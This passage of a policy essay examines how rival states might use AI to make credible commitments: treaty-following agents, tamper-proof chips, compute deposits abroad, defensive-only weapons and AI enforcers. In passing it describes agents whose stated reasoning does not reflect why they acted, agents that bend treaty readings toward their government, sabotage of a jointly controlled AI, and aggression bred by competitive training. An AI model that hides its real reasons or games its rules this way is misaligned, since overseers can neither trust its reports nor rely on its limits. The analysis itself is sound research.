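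Suppose a treaty banned cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and an official told an AI agent to map a foreign military network. The agent would identify and interpret the treaty provisions that might apply, and check any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the chance that the task breached the treaty, and refuse if that chance exceeded a limit set in the treaty. Agents could also carry out promises automatically, such as regular payments to a country that had fallen behind in AI.

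AI systems are already fairly good at legal argument. In a 2025 international moot court competition, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, though the judges found their legal analysis weak. But the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying customary international law even when they had not used it to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of why it acted. *Mind The Gap* (2026) similarly objects that the proposal simply assumes an AI can reflect on legal issues and decide to refuse.

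An agent trained to please its government may also favour readings of the treaty that suit that government. It could conclude that the treaty binds states but not software, unless the text names the agents it covers. And a government could give forbidden work to a department whose agents the treaty left out.

Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that current agents are too brittle and unreliable for the scheme. The wider field is also young. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology, which is far from a working safeguard between rival powers.

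### Chips that enforce limits

China would find a rule in American software easier to trust if the hardware enforced it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a training run had stayed below a compute limit without revealing how much compute it used, or it could block the run. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The chip would also stop working without regular software updates, and several governments would have to sign each change to the rules.

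The shared signatures would ease the commitment problem because a government that renounced the agreement could not rewrite the rules on chips already in use. It could still escape the rules by making ordinary chips, but this would take long enough for its rivals to respond.

Sealed chips could also make it safer to share models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest installing a model on a rival's sealed chips. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. The United States could then give China lasting access to a model without giving away the model itself, although it would have to decide separately whether to share each new model.

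The United States would probably prefer to promise only that it would not threaten China's independence, for instance by developing ways to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. China would have reason to demand a limit on the American lead itself, because nobody can list in advance every invention that might defeat a deterrent. By the time a new one appeared, China might be too weak to bargain.

Both sides would also worry about hidden back doors. One answer is to use two security processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand and a factory had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model, and a single device would almost certainly escape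 inspection. In the worst case, a state could secretly find a flaw that unlocked most of the chips and then refuse to sign the repair.

Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could be stable under three conditions:

- A state that cheated would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race.
- Uncoordinated development would carry at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.
- Winning would be worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement.

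If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating at those limits is worth about as much as the agreement (0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much). A decisive advantage would be worth much more. In the earlier example of a complete shift, the stronger state could take everything instead of the tenth that restraint would leave it. Cheating would then be worth more than restraint unless its chance of success were below about 11 percent, so the rival would have to detect it very early.

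Current AI chips can already encrypt data and certify some facts about the software they run, but Petrie and colleagues thought in 2025 that a design able to resist determined governments could take several years to develop.

### Compute held abroad as a forfeit

A deposit would need less new technology. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States put many AI chips in a country it has little control over. Americans would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas with a deposit of money, the United States might wait until it got the money back and then attack.

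The host would have to be independent enough of Washington to act against it, but not so close to Beijing that it might act on a pretext. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are doubtful choices because all three rely on American protection.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a breach. A missile attack is easy to recognise, but it can be hard to prove who was behind a cyberattack. The United States might instead make new demands that China no longer dared to refuse, and it would be difficult to write a trigger that covered these but not ordinary hard bargaining.

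Somebody would then have to decide whether a breach had occurred. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made punishment the default. If one participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A chip deposit could work similarly if the chips needed a new licence every week and the host could decline to renew it.

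Keeping the deposit large enough is a harder problem. Suppose the United States kept a fifth of its compute abroad, and its total compute grew 2.5 times a year, as in the earlier example of chip sales to China. If it added nothing to the deposit, the chips abroad would make up only 1.3 percent of the total after three years. To hold the share at a fifth, it would have to keep sending a fifth of its new chips abroad. Nobody could force it to continue once it was far ahead, though China would at least see the deliveries stop.

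Losing the full fifth might not hurt much either, because at that rate of growth the United States would make up the loss in about three months. Losing half its compute would set it back by nine months, and losing nine-tenths by two and a half years. A state with a decisive advantage might accept such a delay in return for lasting dominance. The loss would matter more if the chips were running the military operation that broke the promise, but a government would be least willing to keep those chips abroad.

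A state strong enough to dominate China could probably also overpower the country hosting the chips. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on China, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. Tamper-proof cases would also help, because soldiers who captured the building might find the chips disabled. But the United States could threaten the host in advance, or use its better AI to get past the tamper-proofing. The deposit would therefore work best against a state with a moderate lead and worst against one strong enough to dominate China, which is the case China fears most.

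Patell and Guest also consider an arrangement without a host, in which a switch would automatically cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy would then have a strong reason to fake evidence of such a strike. No government appears close to accepting either arrangement.

### Weapons that can only defend

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use for attack. The nearest existing devices are the electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing American nuclear weapons without authorisation. These locks restrain individual officers but not the government, which controls the codes.

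The simplest version would be a missile that disabled itself if it crossed a certain line on the map, since it would only need to determine its own position. A weapon that could never strike first would need a reliable way to identify who had started a war. Its owner could unlock it by faking an attack, and an enemy could keep it locked by concealing a real one. Each side would also have reason to negotiate for tests it secretly knew how to fool.

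Aarne and Petrie imagine AI-controlled drones that would refuse to take part in offensive missions, and call this one of their most speculative ideas. They point out that it is hard to tell from inside a chip whether the chip is controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs.

China would also need proof that most American weapons had such limits and that the United States was not building others without them. Even that might not be enough, because a near-perfect American missile shield would threaten China's ability to retaliate, the danger the ABM Treaty was meant to limit.

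### AI as an enforcer of agreements

In 2026 some writers on AI suggested that AI systems could enforce agreements between rival states. Contracts work within a country because courts and police enforce them, and the American states once created a federal government with power over them all. Rival great powers have never trusted a common institution that much. Supporters think an AI in control of weapons might follow agreed rules indefinitely. The two sides could train it together, inspect it and keep its weights in joint custody. They could begin with small agreements and gradually widen them.

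However, inspecting an AI's weights does not yet reveal how it will behave. One side could sabotage the joint system without the other noticing, and every tool for checking the system would itself need checking. Supporters answer that states do not need certainty, only an arrangement better than war or defeat.

How much certainty they need depends on how bad the alternative is. In the example of a complete shift in power, the weaker state had to be 74 percent sure of its rival's restraint to forgo a preventive war that would do it little damage. If it relied on an AI enforcer, it would need the same confidence in the enforcer. Suppose it saw a 90 percent chance that the design was sound, a 90 percent chance that nobody had sabotaged the system and a 90 percent chance that nobody would alter it later. If these were independent, its overall confidence would be 73 percent, just below the 74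 percent it needed. If a preventive war would do it damage of 0.6, as in the earlier example, 12 percent confidence would be enough.

Building that trust could take longer than the shift in power. Governments may come to rely on AI as it runs more of their armies and economies, but one state could gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. A state that expected to win would have little reason to hand its weapons to an enforcer, so the original commitment problem would return. As the stakes rise, governments might negotiate, or one might attack first out of fear.

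An enforcer that worked could also preserve a bad settlement. The terms would reflect the balance of power when the two sides agreed to them, and political leaders could use the system to protect their own rule. In 1930, the naval powers were able to close the gap their first treaty had left on cruisers, but a permanent enforcer might not allow such corrections.

### Stronger promises and stronger threats

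A state that can bind itself to restraint can also commit to carrying out a threat. This would be more dangerous if the AI systems making the commitments were prone to conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that training AI systems in competitive settings could favour traits such as aggression and vengefulness.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how two AI systems could end up in conflict even though both can make completely credible commitments. If one has committed to accept no less than half of a resource and the other demands 70 percent, they cannot agree, and each carries out its plan for failed bargaining. More flexible commitments could avoid this, for example by letting a system change a demand that turns out to be incompatible with the other side's. But one side might deliberately shut out information so that its rival could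 gain nothing by committing first. If both did this, they might lock in incompatible demands.

Stronger threats could sometimes help a declining state keep the peace. In Fearon's theory, such a state cannot commit to fighting later. A system that automatically retaliated against any new demand would provide that commitment, so the state could wait rather than go to war now. But the system might misclassify an ordinary dispute as a new demand and start a war that neither government wanted.

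Commitments that need both sides' consent are harder to use for blackmail than commitments one party can make alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes between these two kinds, and also between conditional and unconditional promises. Some American states, for example, have made a conditional promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, which takes effect only once enough other states have promised the same. Two rivals could similarly agree that limits on their chips would take effect only when both had installed them, so that neither had to go first.

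Even a device designed only for restraint could invite pressure. Patell and Guest warn that once the United States could bind itself credibly, its rivals might try to force it to commit to far more than respecting their sovereignty.
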